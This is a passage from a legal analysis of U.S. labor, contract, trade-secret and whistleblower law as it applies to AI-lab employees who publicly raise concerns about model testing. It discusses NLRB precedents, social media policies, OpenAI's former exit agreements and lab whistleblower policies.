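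The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, first upheld the Board's decision. Then all its active judges reheard the case, and in July 2017 the majority ruled for MikLin. According to Justia's *MikLin Enterprises, Inc. v. NLRB* (2017), the majority reasoned that the campaign was an effective effort to convince customers that the sandwiches might make them sick, and that it was reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation and income. The majority rejected the Board's view that disloyalty requires a malicious motive. It also thought the harm from a food safety scare would outlast the dispute, since customers might remember the posters long after MikLin granted sick leave.

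Unlike the technicians in Charlotte, the sandwich makers had stated their demand openly. According to LexPlug's *Miklin Enterprises, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, the dissenting judges relied on this difference and thought the Board could reasonably require malice. *Labor Law Recent Case* (2018), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, criticized the majority for reading disloyalty in a way that defeats one of the Act's main purposes, which is to make employers and employees more equal in bargaining. Another objection is that sick leave for food workers matters to customers because sick workers can spread disease, so the employees could hardly have explained their demand to the public without implying something unpleasant about the food. AI testers who want more time have the same problem, because the obvious reason for giving it to them is that a badly tested model might hurt someone.

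MasTec asked the Supreme Court to decide whether disloyalty should depend on the employee's intention or on an objective standard. The Court declined in October 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *MasTec Advanced Technologies v. National Labor Relations Board*, 2017), so the disagreement remains. The D.C. Circuit's decision may also carry less weight now than in 2016, because the judges deferred considerably to the Board, and courts have since stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes. The dissenters in *MikLin* also relied on that deference.

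A California lab's case may not be decided under Ninth Circuit law. The Ninth Circuit applied the Board's more lenient test in the Valley Hospital case, but that ruling is unpublished and does not bind later panels. The Act also lets a company challenge a Board order in the D.C. Circuit or in any circuit where it does business, so a lab with customers in Minnesota could try to take its case to the Eighth Circuit.

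The Board could also become stricter. It has to follow *Jefferson Standard*, but it created the two-part test and can change it. By custom, overturning a precedent takes three votes, and Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (2026) notes that the Republican members have had three since August.

### False statements, confidential records and abuse

An inaccurate statement can still be protected. The Board asks whether the employee knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. An honest mistake about how often a model fails would usually pass this test, but an invented failure would not.

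Leaving out context is riskier. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit's *DirecTV, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, believed that a supervisor had made the "blow up" remark as a joke and that everyone in the room knew it. She argued that the technicians lost their protection by repeating it to the public as a real instruction. Her colleagues disagreed, but AI employees could easily face the same objection. Suppose an engineer publishes one alarming reply without mentioning that the model gave it once in 10,000 attempts, or only after she had disabled a safeguard. The reply is genuine, but the lab could argue that she knowingly misled the public.

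An employee may have a right to discuss a subject without having a right to take the company's confidential records on it. The software employee who created a shared salary spreadsheet won his case in May 2026, and the NLRB (2026) notes that the court treated salary sharing as an established right. But the employees in that case were sharing their own pay. The Board has long distinguished between information that employees learn in the ordinary course of their work and an employer's private records. In *International Business Machines* (1982), it allowed IBM to dismiss an employee who had distributed pay documents that the company had marked confidential, even though pay is central to what Section 7 covers.

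Internal test logs are less central to what the law protects than pay is. A tester who describes in her own words how a shortened schedule affected her team therefore has a stronger claim to protection than one who copies the logs, even if both make the same point. It is a separate question whether the lab's confidentiality policy is valid or whether the logs contain trade secrets.

Employees can also lose protection for abusive conduct, such as slurs or threats, and on September 23, 2026, the Board made it easier for employers to discipline them for it. Under a 2023 decision, the Board had given employees some leeway for losing their temper in a labor dispute. For an outburst at a manager, it considered where the exchange took place, what it was about, how bad the outburst was and whether the employer had provoked it by breaking the law, according to the National Law Review. It used different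 tests for other settings, including social media posts.

The Board has returned to a standard from 2020, in a ruling that Duane Morris' *NLRB Affirms in Precedential Decision* (2026) identifies as *Lion Elastomers III*. The test is whether the employer was punishing the protected activity or the abuse. The General Counsel must show that the employer knew of the activity and was hostile to it, but the employer can still win by proving that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. If an engineer curses at an executive in a chat about testing cuts, the lab no longer has to be more lenient because the argument was heated. But if the lab has ignored worse language from other people, she can use that to argue that it fired her for the complaint.

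The Board may revisit its new ruling. Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026) reports that the Board relied mostly on procedural grounds, and Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* finds that this leaves the Board's view of outbursts somewhat uncertain. The ruling concerns abusive behavior and does not appear to change the law on polite but damaging criticism of a product.

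### The logs and the joint statement

The tester in Version A has no Section 7 claim because she posted her logs alone and so did not engage in concerted activity. She would probably have no claim even if her whole team had posted them with her. Replies in which a model recommends dangerous doses of medicine concern patient safety, and Reed and Gunnersen lost on that ground. Like the technicians in Charlotte, the team would also be experts publicly attacking their employer's product without mentioning any dispute about their work, and the accuracy of the logs would not protect them. If they added a paragraph about cuts to testing time, they would have a better argument that they acted for a protected purpose, but the lab could still say that it fired them for publishing its records.

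The five colleagues in Version B have a much better case, and the Board would probably rule for them under the law as it stood in early December 2026. They published no records, and they complained about testing time, which is close to a nurse's complaint about staffing. The lab would reply that they were really criticizing its decision to release the model so soon. They could weaken that reply by explaining how the cuts affected their own work and asking for something specific, such as two more weeks of testing or three more testers. It would also help if they had first raised the problem with their managers, as the DirecTV technicians did.

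A court might be less sympathetic than the Board. Under the Eighth Circuit's approach, the lab could argue that telling users a chatbot may recommend a dangerous dose is much like telling customers a sandwich may make them ill, and that the damage would continue after the lab restored the testing time. The five could answer that the model had actually given this advice, whereas the sandwich makers warned of what might happen. But that might not be enough, because the technicians in Charlotte had not misstated their facts either.

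The colleagues should also be careful about claiming that the cuts "caused" the failure. They do not have to be right, but they need an honest basis for believing it. If they had seen an internal analysis that traced the failure to a flaw in the training data and did not mention it, the lab could accuse them of knowingly misleading the public. They would be safer describing the checks they had no time to run and explaining why they believe those checks would have caught the problem.

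## Can a lab's social media and confidentiality policies forbid such posts?

A lab that wants to punish the tester or her five colleagues would probably begin with its own policies. Most large employers have a social media policy and a confidentiality policy, which labor lawyers call work rules. A policy can't take away a Section 7 right, but it can forbid many posts that Section 7 doesn't protect. Most disputes are about vague wording that covers both protected and unprotected posts.

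### Rules that nobody has enforced

An employer can violate the NLRA simply by keeping a rule on its books, because a rule mostly affects the people who obey it. The Board has taken this position since 1943, and the federal appeals courts accept it. An engineer who reads that she may lose her job over any post that harms the company will probably say nothing about cuts to testing time, and the Board will have no firing to review. The employer's intentions don't matter. In 1963 the Board held that an ambiguous rule is invalid if employees may misread it and give up their rights, even if the employer interprets it lawfully.

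Some rules are plainly illegal because they explicitly forbid protected activity. Bloomberg Law reported that in April 2026 the Board ruled against RRI West Management, which had forbidden employees to discuss wages, hours and concerns about COVID-19 and had fired someone for doing so. A rule is also unlawful if the employer adopts it in response to protected activity. A lab would have this problem if five employees complained publicly about testing and it banned posts on the subject a week later.

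The harder cases involve rules that don't mention protected activity but might prohibit it, such as a ban on "disparaging" posts. The Board has changed its test for such rules twice since 2004.

### From Lutheran Heritage to Stericycle

In *Lutheran Heritage Village-Livonia* (2004), the Board voted three to two to uphold a retirement community's rules against harassment and abusive language. It held that such a rule is unlawful if employees "would reasonably construe" it to prohibit Section 7 activity, not merely if they could read it that way, and that the Board should not read phrases in isolation.

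Later Boards used this test to strike down many policies. In *William Beaumont Hospital* (2016), for example, the Board rejected a hospital's ban on "negative or disparaging comments" because employees would take it to cover complaints about their working conditions. Philip Miscimarra, a Republican member, dissented, objecting that the test ignored employers' reasons for having a rule. The majority replied that employers could protect their interests by writing narrower rules.

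The Board adopted Miscimarra's view in *Boeing* (2017), when he was chairman. Under the new test, the Board would weigh a rule's effect on employees' rights against the employer's justifications, and sort rules into those that are always lawful, those that need individual scrutiny, and those that are always unlawful. Boeing, which builds military aircraft, had restricted the use of cameras on its property. The Board thought the effect on employees was "comparatively slight" and upheld the rule. It also declared all such camera rules lawful, along with all rules requiring basic civility, although the case involved no civility rule. A 2019 decision, *LA Specialty Produce*, added that a reasonable employee does not view every policy "through the prism of the NLRA."

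The Board replaced that approach in the NLRB's *Stericycle, Inc. and Teamsters Local 628* (2023). Its test has two steps:

1. The General Counsel must show that an employee could reasonably read the rule as restricting Section 7 activity. The Board imagines a reader who depends on her job, is thinking about acting with colleagues, and is not a lawyer. If she could reasonably read the rule as a threat, it is presumptively unlawful, even if a harmless reading is just as reasonable.
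2. The employer can rebut the presumption by proving that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest, and that a narrower rule would not serve it.

The largest practical change from *Boeing* is that a rule must be as narrow as the employer's interests allow. Under *Boeing*, it could be much broader than necessary if those interests outweighed the burden on employees' rights. The *Stericycle* majority used Boeing's camera rule as an example, noting that employees may photograph a recurring hazard to support a complaint to management. A tester who screenshots an unrealistic testing schedule is doing much the same thing. A lab could probably justify banning cameras near the machines that hold its model weights, but under *Stericycle* it would have to explain why the ban should also cover the cafeteria.

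Employers liked *Boeing* because they could tell in advance which policies were safe. The NLRB conceded in *Stericycle* that its new standard would not provide complete certainty. "Could reasonably read" is also an easy standard to meet, since a nervous employee can find a threat in almost any general rule. But the employer chooses the words, and a large AI company can easily afford to have a lawyer add a sentence about what the policy does not cover, while an employee who guesses wrong about an unclear policy may lose her job.

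### Stericycle in December 2026

*Stericycle* appears to have still been the law in early December 2026, as no decision overruling it had come to light. It may not last much longer. In her memorandum of August 26, 2026, Carey said that she was already arguing for its reversal in a case against Honeywell. She also planned to challenge *Miller Plastic*, but was still waiting for an opportunity. She did not say in the memorandum what should replace *Stericycle*, but a return to something like *Boeing* seems most likely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026) describes expectations that the new Board will give employers more flexibility over workplace rules.

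*Honeywell International, Inc. and Stephen Ferguson, an Individual* is about confidentiality terms in an employment agreement, so it could directly affect AI labs. According to Key (2026), Ferguson filed his charge in October 2023, the agency issued a complaint in July 2025, and the judge held a one-day trial by video that December. The judge applied *Stericycle*, and Honeywell asked the Board to review her decision. Because such a case can take years and the Board often applies a new standard to pending cases, an AI employee who files a charge while *Stericycle* is in force may have it decided under a different test.

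The General Counsel has also made these charges a lower priority. In February 2026, Carey encouraged regional offices to police workplace rules less aggressively, according to Proskauer's *No Harm, No Foul*. According to Morgan Lewis' *NLRB General Counsel Issues Updated Case Handling Guidance* (2026), if an employer changes or withdraws a challenged rule, the regional office is supposed to dismiss the charge or ask the employee to withdraw it. A lab could therefore keep an overbroad policy for years and drop it when someone complains. Even when a challenge to a rule the employer never enforced fully succeeds, the employer usually only has to withdraw the rule and post a notice, without paying a fine.

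### Rulings on social media policies

The Board's first major ruling on a social media policy was *Costco Wholesale Corp.* (2012). Costco had warned employees that they could face discipline for electronic posts that "damage the Company, defame any individual or damage any person's reputation." The Board held this rule unlawful because it clearly covered group protests about how Costco treated its staff, and nothing in the policy suggested an exception for them. The Board upheld another rule requiring employees to use "appropriate business decorum" when communicating with others.

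The sports bar that fired two employees over a Facebook discussion of their taxes also had an internet policy that banned "inappropriate discussions about the company, management, and/or co-workers." In *Three D* (2014), often called *Triple Play* after the bar, the Board struck down the ban. The bar had never defined "inappropriate," and other employees could infer from the two firings that the word covered discussions like the one on Facebook. The Board struck down the ban even though the policy ended with a statement that it had no effect where state or federal law precluded it. A federal appeals court affirmed the decision in 2015 in an unpublished order.

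In *Chipotle* (2016), James Kennedy, a restaurant worker in Pennsylvania, complained on Twitter about the company's pay. A manager showed him the social media policy and asked him to delete the tweets, which he did. The policy prohibited "disparaging, false, misleading" statements about Chipotle and warned against spreading "confidential" information, without defining the term. The Board held these parts unlawful. Section 7 protects honest mistakes, so an employer can't prohibit all false statements.

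The Board found, however, that Kennedy's tweets were not concerted activity. They concerned working conditions, but he had been tweeting only for himself, so Chipotle had not broken the law by asking him to delete them. It did break the law when it later fired him over a petition about missed breaks, which was concerted activity because he had circulated it among his coworkers.

These decisions all predate *Boeing*, and much of the wording would have survived under it. In *Stericycle*, the NLRB listed the kinds of rules it had treated as always lawful during the *Boeing* years, including non-disparagement rules, social media restrictions, and confidentiality rules for proprietary information. *Stericycle* withdrew that blanket approval, so lawyers can again use the older cases as a guide.

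Bans on speaking to the press have generally been found unlawful, whichever test the Board applied. Tesla had told employees not to talk to the media about the company without written permission, and in 2021 the Board held that such a rule is always unlawful, even under *Boeing*. (A federal appeals court ruled for Tesla in that case in 2024, but the dispute there was over a tweet by Elon Musk and a dismissal.) A company may still decide who speaks on its behalf, so a lab can forbid an engineer to pose as its spokesperson, but it can't forbid her to tell a reporter that her team is short of testers.

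A hospital in Maine fired Karen-Jo Young, an activities coordinator, after she wrote to a local newspaper about staffing shortages. Its policy prohibited employees from giving the news media information about the hospital without involving its public relations staff. The National Labor Relations Board held both the policy and the firing unlawful in 2020, and a federal appeals court upheld the order the next year. But the Board approved a revised policy that expressly exempted employees' own communications about labor disputes and other concerted activity.

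Recent cases against technology companies have only partly answered this question. In 2024, the General Counsel's office accused Apple of having overly broad confidentiality and social media rules, but Apple settled over the rules in 2025, so the Board did not rule on their wording. Tesla won a case about its Buffalo plant on October 28, 2026, the date in the docket for NLRB's *Tesla, Inc*. According to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*, the Board found that Tesla could restrict the use of its technology at the plant, where employees were organizing. The Board applied a 2019 ruling, apparently *Caesars Entertainment*, which generally lets employers keep Section 7 activity off their email and other systems. The Tesla decision has little bearing on what employees may post from their own accounts, but colleagues planning a joint statement would be wise to write it on their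 own phones.

### An unlawful policy and a lawful firing

An employee who proves that a policy is unlawful does not necessarily get her job back. The best-known example is *Karl Knauz Motors* (2012), about a BMW salesman in Illinois named Robert Becker. His dealership served hot dogs and chips at an event to launch a new car. Becker and other salespeople had said at a staff meeting that this looked cheap and might cost them commissions. Becker posted sarcastic comments and photographs of the food on Facebook.

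He also posted photographs of an accident at the Land Rover dealership next door, which had the same owner. A salesperson there had let a customer's 13-year-old son sit behind the wheel, and the boy had driven over his father's foot and into a pond. Becker joked about the accident, and his employer fired him.

The administrative law judge found that the posts about the food were protected because the salespeople had discussed the event together and it could affect their pay. He found that the accident post was not protected because Becker had posted it for fun, without discussing it with anyone, and it had no connection to his working conditions. He also found that the dealership had fired Becker only for the accident post, so the firing was lawful. The Board agreed and saw no need to decide whether the other posts were protected. But in the same decision it struck down the dealership's courtesy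 rule, which prohibited language that "injures the image or reputation of the Dealership."

*Knauz* and *Costco* are weaker as precedents because the Board lacked a quorum when it decided them. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014) that several appointments to the Board in January 2012 were invalid. Lawyers still cite both cases as examples of the Board's reasoning, and *Chipotle* separately supports the central point of *Knauz*, since it also involved an unlawful policy and unprotected posts.

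An employee has another argument if the employer gives the unlawful policy as its reason for firing her. In *Continental Group* (2011), the Board held that discipline under an overbroad rule is unlawful if the employee broke the rule through protected activity or through conduct that "otherwise implicates the concerns underlying Section 7." That conduct can include something she did alone, such as seeking higher wages, which was the Board's example.

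The employer can still defend itself by showing that the conduct actually interfered with the employee's work, her colleagues' work or the company's operations, and that it punished her for the interference and not for breaking the rule. The doctrine also does not protect employees whose conduct had nothing to do with Section 7. The employee in *Continental Group* lost because he had been sleeping on the property, even though the off-duty access rule he broke was overbroad. Carey did not include *Continental Group* on her August list, and it appears to remain good law.

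*Continental Group* could protect an AI employee who speaks up alone. Suppose an engineer decides on her own to post that her lab has halved the time she gets to test each model. Her post is not concerted activity, so the lab could ordinarily fire her for it. But if the lab fires her for breaking an unlawfully broad social media policy, she can argue that the firing is unlawful because her complaint about her workload touches the concerns behind Section 7. A careful lab would avoid this argument by not citing the policy, though it might then have trouble explaining the firing.

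### Two sample clauses

An AI lab might adopt this clause, which is probably too broad:

> Employees must not post anything that disparages the company or its models or could damage its reputation, and must not disclose confidential information.

Under *Stericycle*, the clause is probably unlawful. An engineer could reasonably think that a public complaint about understaffing would damage the lab's reputation, and "confidential information" could include her salary or her team's deadlines. The lab has a legitimate interest in its reputation and secrets, but it could protect both with narrower wording. The clause closely resembles the ones in *Costco* and *Chipotle*.

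Under *Boeing*, most of it would probably survive, because the Board treated non-disparagement and social media rules as lawful in those years. The undefined reference to confidential information would be more doubtful, because the Board approved confidentiality rules for proprietary information but rejected rules against discussing pay. The lab would have a better chance if the rest of its policy made clear that the term meant technical and commercial secrets.

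A safer clause would identify what the lab wants to protect:

> Employees may not publish model weights, source code, customer data or internal test records. They may discuss pay, staffing, workload and testing time with anyone, including the press.

This clause is probably lawful under both tests. It should pass *Boeing* because it protects proprietary information without restricting discussion of working conditions. It should pass *Stericycle* because an employee who isn't a lawyer can tell that she may complain to a reporter about her deadlines. The NLRB said in *Stericycle* that it would consider explanations and examples in a rule, and these are more useful than a general promise to respect employees' legal rights. It cited *First Transit* (2014), in which it had found that an employer's general policy on freedom of association did not make its other rules lawful.

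"Internal test records" is the phrase most open to challenge. A tester could argue that she needs the records to prove that the lab cut corners, and that the lab could have banned posting only those that reveal trade secrets or dangerous capabilities. The lab would answer that a tester often can't tell which record would help someone defeat a safeguard, and that she can still describe her working conditions in her own words. The lab has the better argument. In 2012, the Board's acting General Counsel approved a Walmart social media policy that told employees not to post internal reports. He approved it because its examples made clear that it did not cover protected activity. His opinion does not bind the Board, but the sample clause follows the same approach.

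In Version A, the lab could fire the tester under the narrow clause for posting her logs. If the lab had the broad clause instead, she could probably get it struck down under *Stericycle*, but she would still be likely to lose her job. *Continental Group* would probably not help her, because her logs are about patients' safety and not her working conditions. Striking down the courtesy rule did not save Becker's job either.

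The narrow clause would permit the joint statement in Version B, since the five colleagues discussed testing time and published no records. A lab cannot use a policy to punish protected activity, whether the Board applies *Stericycle* or *Boeing*, so even if the broad clause appears to forbid the statement, the lab would have to argue that the statement was unprotected for some other reason, such as disloyalty. The choice between the tests matters more to employees who have not yet spoken, because under *Boeing* the lab could probably keep most of the broad clause in its handbook, where it might deter them from signing.

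## What can a lab enforce through contracts and trade secret law?

A lab may also have a signed agreement with the employee. An employee who breaks a work rule mostly risks her job, but the company can sue her for breaking a contract, which can bind her long after she leaves.

### What employees sign

New hires at technology companies typically sign a confidentiality agreement covering almost everything nonpublic about the company's products, research and plans. These agreements cover much more than trade secret law does. An embarrassing test result that no competitor would want can still be "confidential information" under the contract.

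A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, including true criticism based on public facts. Companies usually ask for one when somebody leaves, in exchange for severance pay.

AI labs also pay staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) over several years. If a lab isn't publicly traded, an employee may be able to sell her shares only when the lab arranges a sale, so it can keep some power over her even after her equity vests.

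Many employers add an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court allowed employers to make each employee arbitrate alone. The clause can't stop an employee from filing a charge with the NLRB, and Congress has exempted some claims from these clauses, including whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

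Arbitrators can act quickly against someone who speaks out. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, published a memoir critical of the company in March 2025. Meta invoked the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement, and within days an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. Her publisher, which had not signed the agreement, kept selling the book. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) includes the episode in Meta's record.

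### OpenAI's exit agreements

The journalist Kelsey Piper first reported in Vox on May 17, 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements banned former employees for life from criticizing the company, and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it (quoted in Willison 2024). Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose equity likely worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

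Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in the documents and that he had not known about it, according to the statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper then reported in a second article that corporate documents Altman had signed in 2023 contained similar powers over equity. In two cases she reviewed, OpenAI had given departing employees seven days to sign.

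On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed a non-disparagement agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also released most of them from these agreements. The release covered one-directional agreements, in which only the employee had promised not to criticize. *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong post, suggested that some prominent safety researchers may never have received the message. Outsiders could not easily check, because anyone still under the agreement was forbidden to discuss it.

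One legal weakness of the original terms was that they offered employees equity they had already earned. Under ordinary contract law, a new promise isn't binding if the company gives only what it already owes in return. OpenAI would have answered that its equity documents had always required employees to sign a release to keep their units, but no court decided the question.

In June, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the labs to stop using such agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*.

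### The complaint to the SEC

Whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets. Their lawyers wrote to its chair on July 1, 2024, to ask for aggressive enforcement of the agency's rules, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reports that they objected to non-disparagement clauses with no exception for disclosures to the SEC. They also alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive SEC whistleblower rewards. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained the lawyers' letter, wrote to Altman a month later that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to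 regulators (Grassley, 2024).

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011. It forbids anyone to "impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the contractor KBR $130,000 without finding that KBR's wording had deterred any employee. The rule also covers private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that paid $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower rewards.

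The SEC is not publicly known to have penalized OpenAI over the agreements. A penalty would have done little for an employee who wanted to speak publicly, because Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC, not with reporters. The communication must also concern a possible securities violation. A chatbot's recommendation of a dangerous dose isn't one, but the company might have violated securities law if it had told investors that its testing ruled out such replies.

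### What the labs now promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, allows staff to report to outside authorities, including several agencies, Congress and the California Attorney General, without telling the company first. OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a good-faith concern that its products could harm people, whether or not the company has broken a law. That promise is broader than the protection in most whistleblower statutes. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, called the policy the most comprehensive of its kind at any frontier AI company.

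Reporters are not among OpenAI's outside authorities. The company's examples of misconduct include leaking confidential information to the media and taking documents outside its computer systems, "unless protected by law." In an appendix, the company acknowledges that European Union law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the danger is imminent or when nobody acted on an earlier report. An OpenAI engineer in Dublin may therefore have a legal right to go to a newspaper when a colleague in San Francisco would not. OpenAI (2026) also says that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

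Anthropic's promise about public criticism is more explicit. The July 2026 version of its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, commits the company not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from "publicly raising safety concerns." It also allows anyone who signs a non-disparagement clause with the company to reveal that the clause exists. But this commitment does not cover confidentiality agreements, so an employee who publishes internal records can't rely on it.

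In March 2026, Anthropic also posted an updated policy on reporting violations of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). AIWI wanted to know the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that the law protects people who make these internal reports from retaliation.

Other labs had promised less when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) compared them that November. It scored labs out of 10 on how well they inform employees about external reporting channels and protect their right to use them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 10, Meta 5 and xAI 3. OpenAI could receive this score and still ban leaks to the media.

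An employee who relied on one of these promises could ask a court to enforce it. But companies can change their policies. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court let an employer end an open-ended job security policy after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice. An employee should therefore keep a copy of the version in force when she speaks, and would be safer if her own contract included the promise.

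### McLaren Macomb and severance agreements

Federal labor law limits what a company can ask of employees it lets go. McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, permanently furloughed 11 employees during the pandemic and offered them severance pay if they kept the terms secret and said nothing that could harm the hospital's image. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the NLRB held that the hospital had violated the NLRA merely by offering this agreement, because such broad terms discourage people from discussing working conditions or helping the NLRB. The decision overruled two from 2020 that had been more favorable to employers, as Axley's *Will the New NLRB Sever from Severance Agreement Precedents on Gag Clauses?* explains. A federal appeals court enforced the NLRB's order in 2024 without deciding whether the NLRB had been right to overrule the 2020 decisions.

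An employee can therefore challenge the terms without signing them. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement, which banned criticism for life, would almost certainly have failed this test for any employee the Act covers.

The NLRB may overrule *McLaren Macomb*. Its former General Counsel had interpreted the decision broadly, arguing that it sometimes protected supervisors too, but her successor rescinded that guidance in February 2025, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cementing Directional Shift NLRB Advice Memorandum Confirms Lawfulness of Non Competes* (2026). In April 2026, the Board unanimously applied the decision to Prime Communications, but two of the three members said they were open to reconsidering it (NLRB, 2026). A judge applied it again in May, according to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026). Carey has asked the Board to overrule it in a case against Valley Radiology.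 The decision was apparently still in force in early December 2026.

Even if it survives, a careful lab can avoid it by writing a clause that lets former employees discuss pay, staffing and testing time but forbids them to call the lab's models dangerous. The Board would have much less reason to object, because criticism of a product often falls outside Section 7.

### Trade secrets and the immunity for whistleblowers

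Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can ask a court to order an employee to stop disclosing a secret and to pay for the company's losses. If she acted willfully and maliciously, the court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages. Criminal charges are less likely for a public warning, because under the main federal offense the employee must intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and a tester who posts logs to protect patients doesn't obviously intend that.

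Section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code contains the Act's immunity for employees, contractors and consultants who confidentially report suspected lawbreaking to an attorney or to a federal, state or local official. It protects them from liability under both federal and state trade secret law. They may also include a trade secret in a court filing under seal, which keeps it from the public. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of a confidentiality agreement can't recover the extra damages or its legal fees from the employee who signed it.

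In Version C, the tester could use this immunity when she sends her logs to the attorney general. She has to suspect that the lab broke the law, but she doesn't have to prove it. If the lab had advertised the model as reliable on medical questions, for example, she might suspect false advertising. Believing that the model is dangerous would not be enough by itself.

The immunity has other gaps. It does not expressly cover breach of contract, so a lab could still sue under the confidentiality agreement, and the employee would have to argue that public policy makes the agreement unenforceable against a report to the government. It also doesn't excuse breaking into a computer system to get the evidence. The employee may have to prove that she qualifies, too. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge refused to dismiss an insurer's suit at the outset against an employee who had given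 company documents to his lawyer, because the facts supporting his immunity were not yet established.

Section 1833(b) does not cover disclosures to a journalist or in a public post. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that the bills could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, endorse SB 53 in September 2025.

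### Can evidence of a failure be a trade secret?

A trade secret must be valuable because competitors, or others who could profit from it, don't know it, so avoiding embarrassment doesn't count. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in a footnote to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about test data that pesticide makers had given to the government. If publishing the data reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the Court explained, the loss comes from customers valuing the product less, not from the company losing an advantage over competitors. The same is true when a lab's users leave after reading that its model gave dangerous medical advice.

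But records of a failure can contain valuable information too. Courts recognize that knowing what doesn't work can be a trade secret, because it saves a rival from repeating expensive experiments. The answer therefore depends on the record:

- **Outputs.** A harmful reply from a public model is a weak candidate, since anyone might get the same reply by asking. A reply from an unreleased model is a stronger one, because it could reveal what the lab is building.
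- **Prompts.** One ordinary question about a medicine is hardly a secret. A collection of thousands of test questions that specialists spent months writing probably is, because a rival could use it for its own testing.
- **Logs.** These often include settings, hidden instructions or the names of internal tools alongside the exchange itself. The lab would build its case on those details.
- **Incident reports.** The fact that a model harmed someone has little competitive value. An analysis tracing the failure to a particular training method could have a great deal.

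A lab might also argue that criminals would pay for a prompt that defeats a safeguard. The statute's wording gives this argument some support, because the person who could profit from the secret doesn't have to be a competitor.

An employee who published a real trade secret could still argue that the public needed to know it. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of the law, suggests that courts are likely to excuse some disclosures relevant to public health or safety. That argument is risky for public disclosures, since the immunity Congress created covers only confidential reports.

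Courts are more reluctant to stop publishers. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge refused to bar a website owner from publishing Ford's internal documents, some of them about engine quality, because the First Amendment strongly disfavors such orders. But Lane had never worked for Ford or promised it confidentiality, so his position was closer to that of a newspaper that receives a tester's logs than to that of the tester.

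### State limits on secrecy agreements

Several laws restrict secrecy agreements, but many cover only harassment or discrimination. The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 applies only to sexual harassment and sexual assault disputes, and only to agreements signed before the dispute arose. New York's restrictions on settlements cover discrimination, harassment and related retaliation, and one California statute on settlements has a similar scope. None of these laws would help an employee who wants to discuss an unsafe model.

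Other state laws are broader. California's Government Code section 12964.5 limits non-disparagement and separation agreements that would stop employees from disclosing workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful, not only harassment. Washington State voids agreements to keep quiet about workplace conduct that goes against a "clear mandate of public policy." An engineer in Seattle might argue that a safety failure fits that phrase, but she would have to show that the failure was workplace conduct and identify the policy it went against.

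California Labor Code section 232.5 may be more useful to someone who speaks alone, because it does not require concerted activity. It forbids employers from requiring silence about working conditions or firing someone for disclosing them. An engineer who posts by herself that her lab has halved its testing time could rely on it, but it does not authorize her to reveal trade secrets or proprietary information. SB 53 also bars some contracts that would prevent the disclosures it protects.

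### Defamation and computer access

To win a defamation suit, a lab would have to show that the employee made a false statement of fact that damaged its reputation. A prominent lab would probably also have to prove that she knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. In California, she could ask a court to dismiss a weak suit early and make the lab pay her legal fees. Even if her statement was accurate, the lab may still have a claim against her for breaching a confidentiality agreement, because truth is no defense to that claim.

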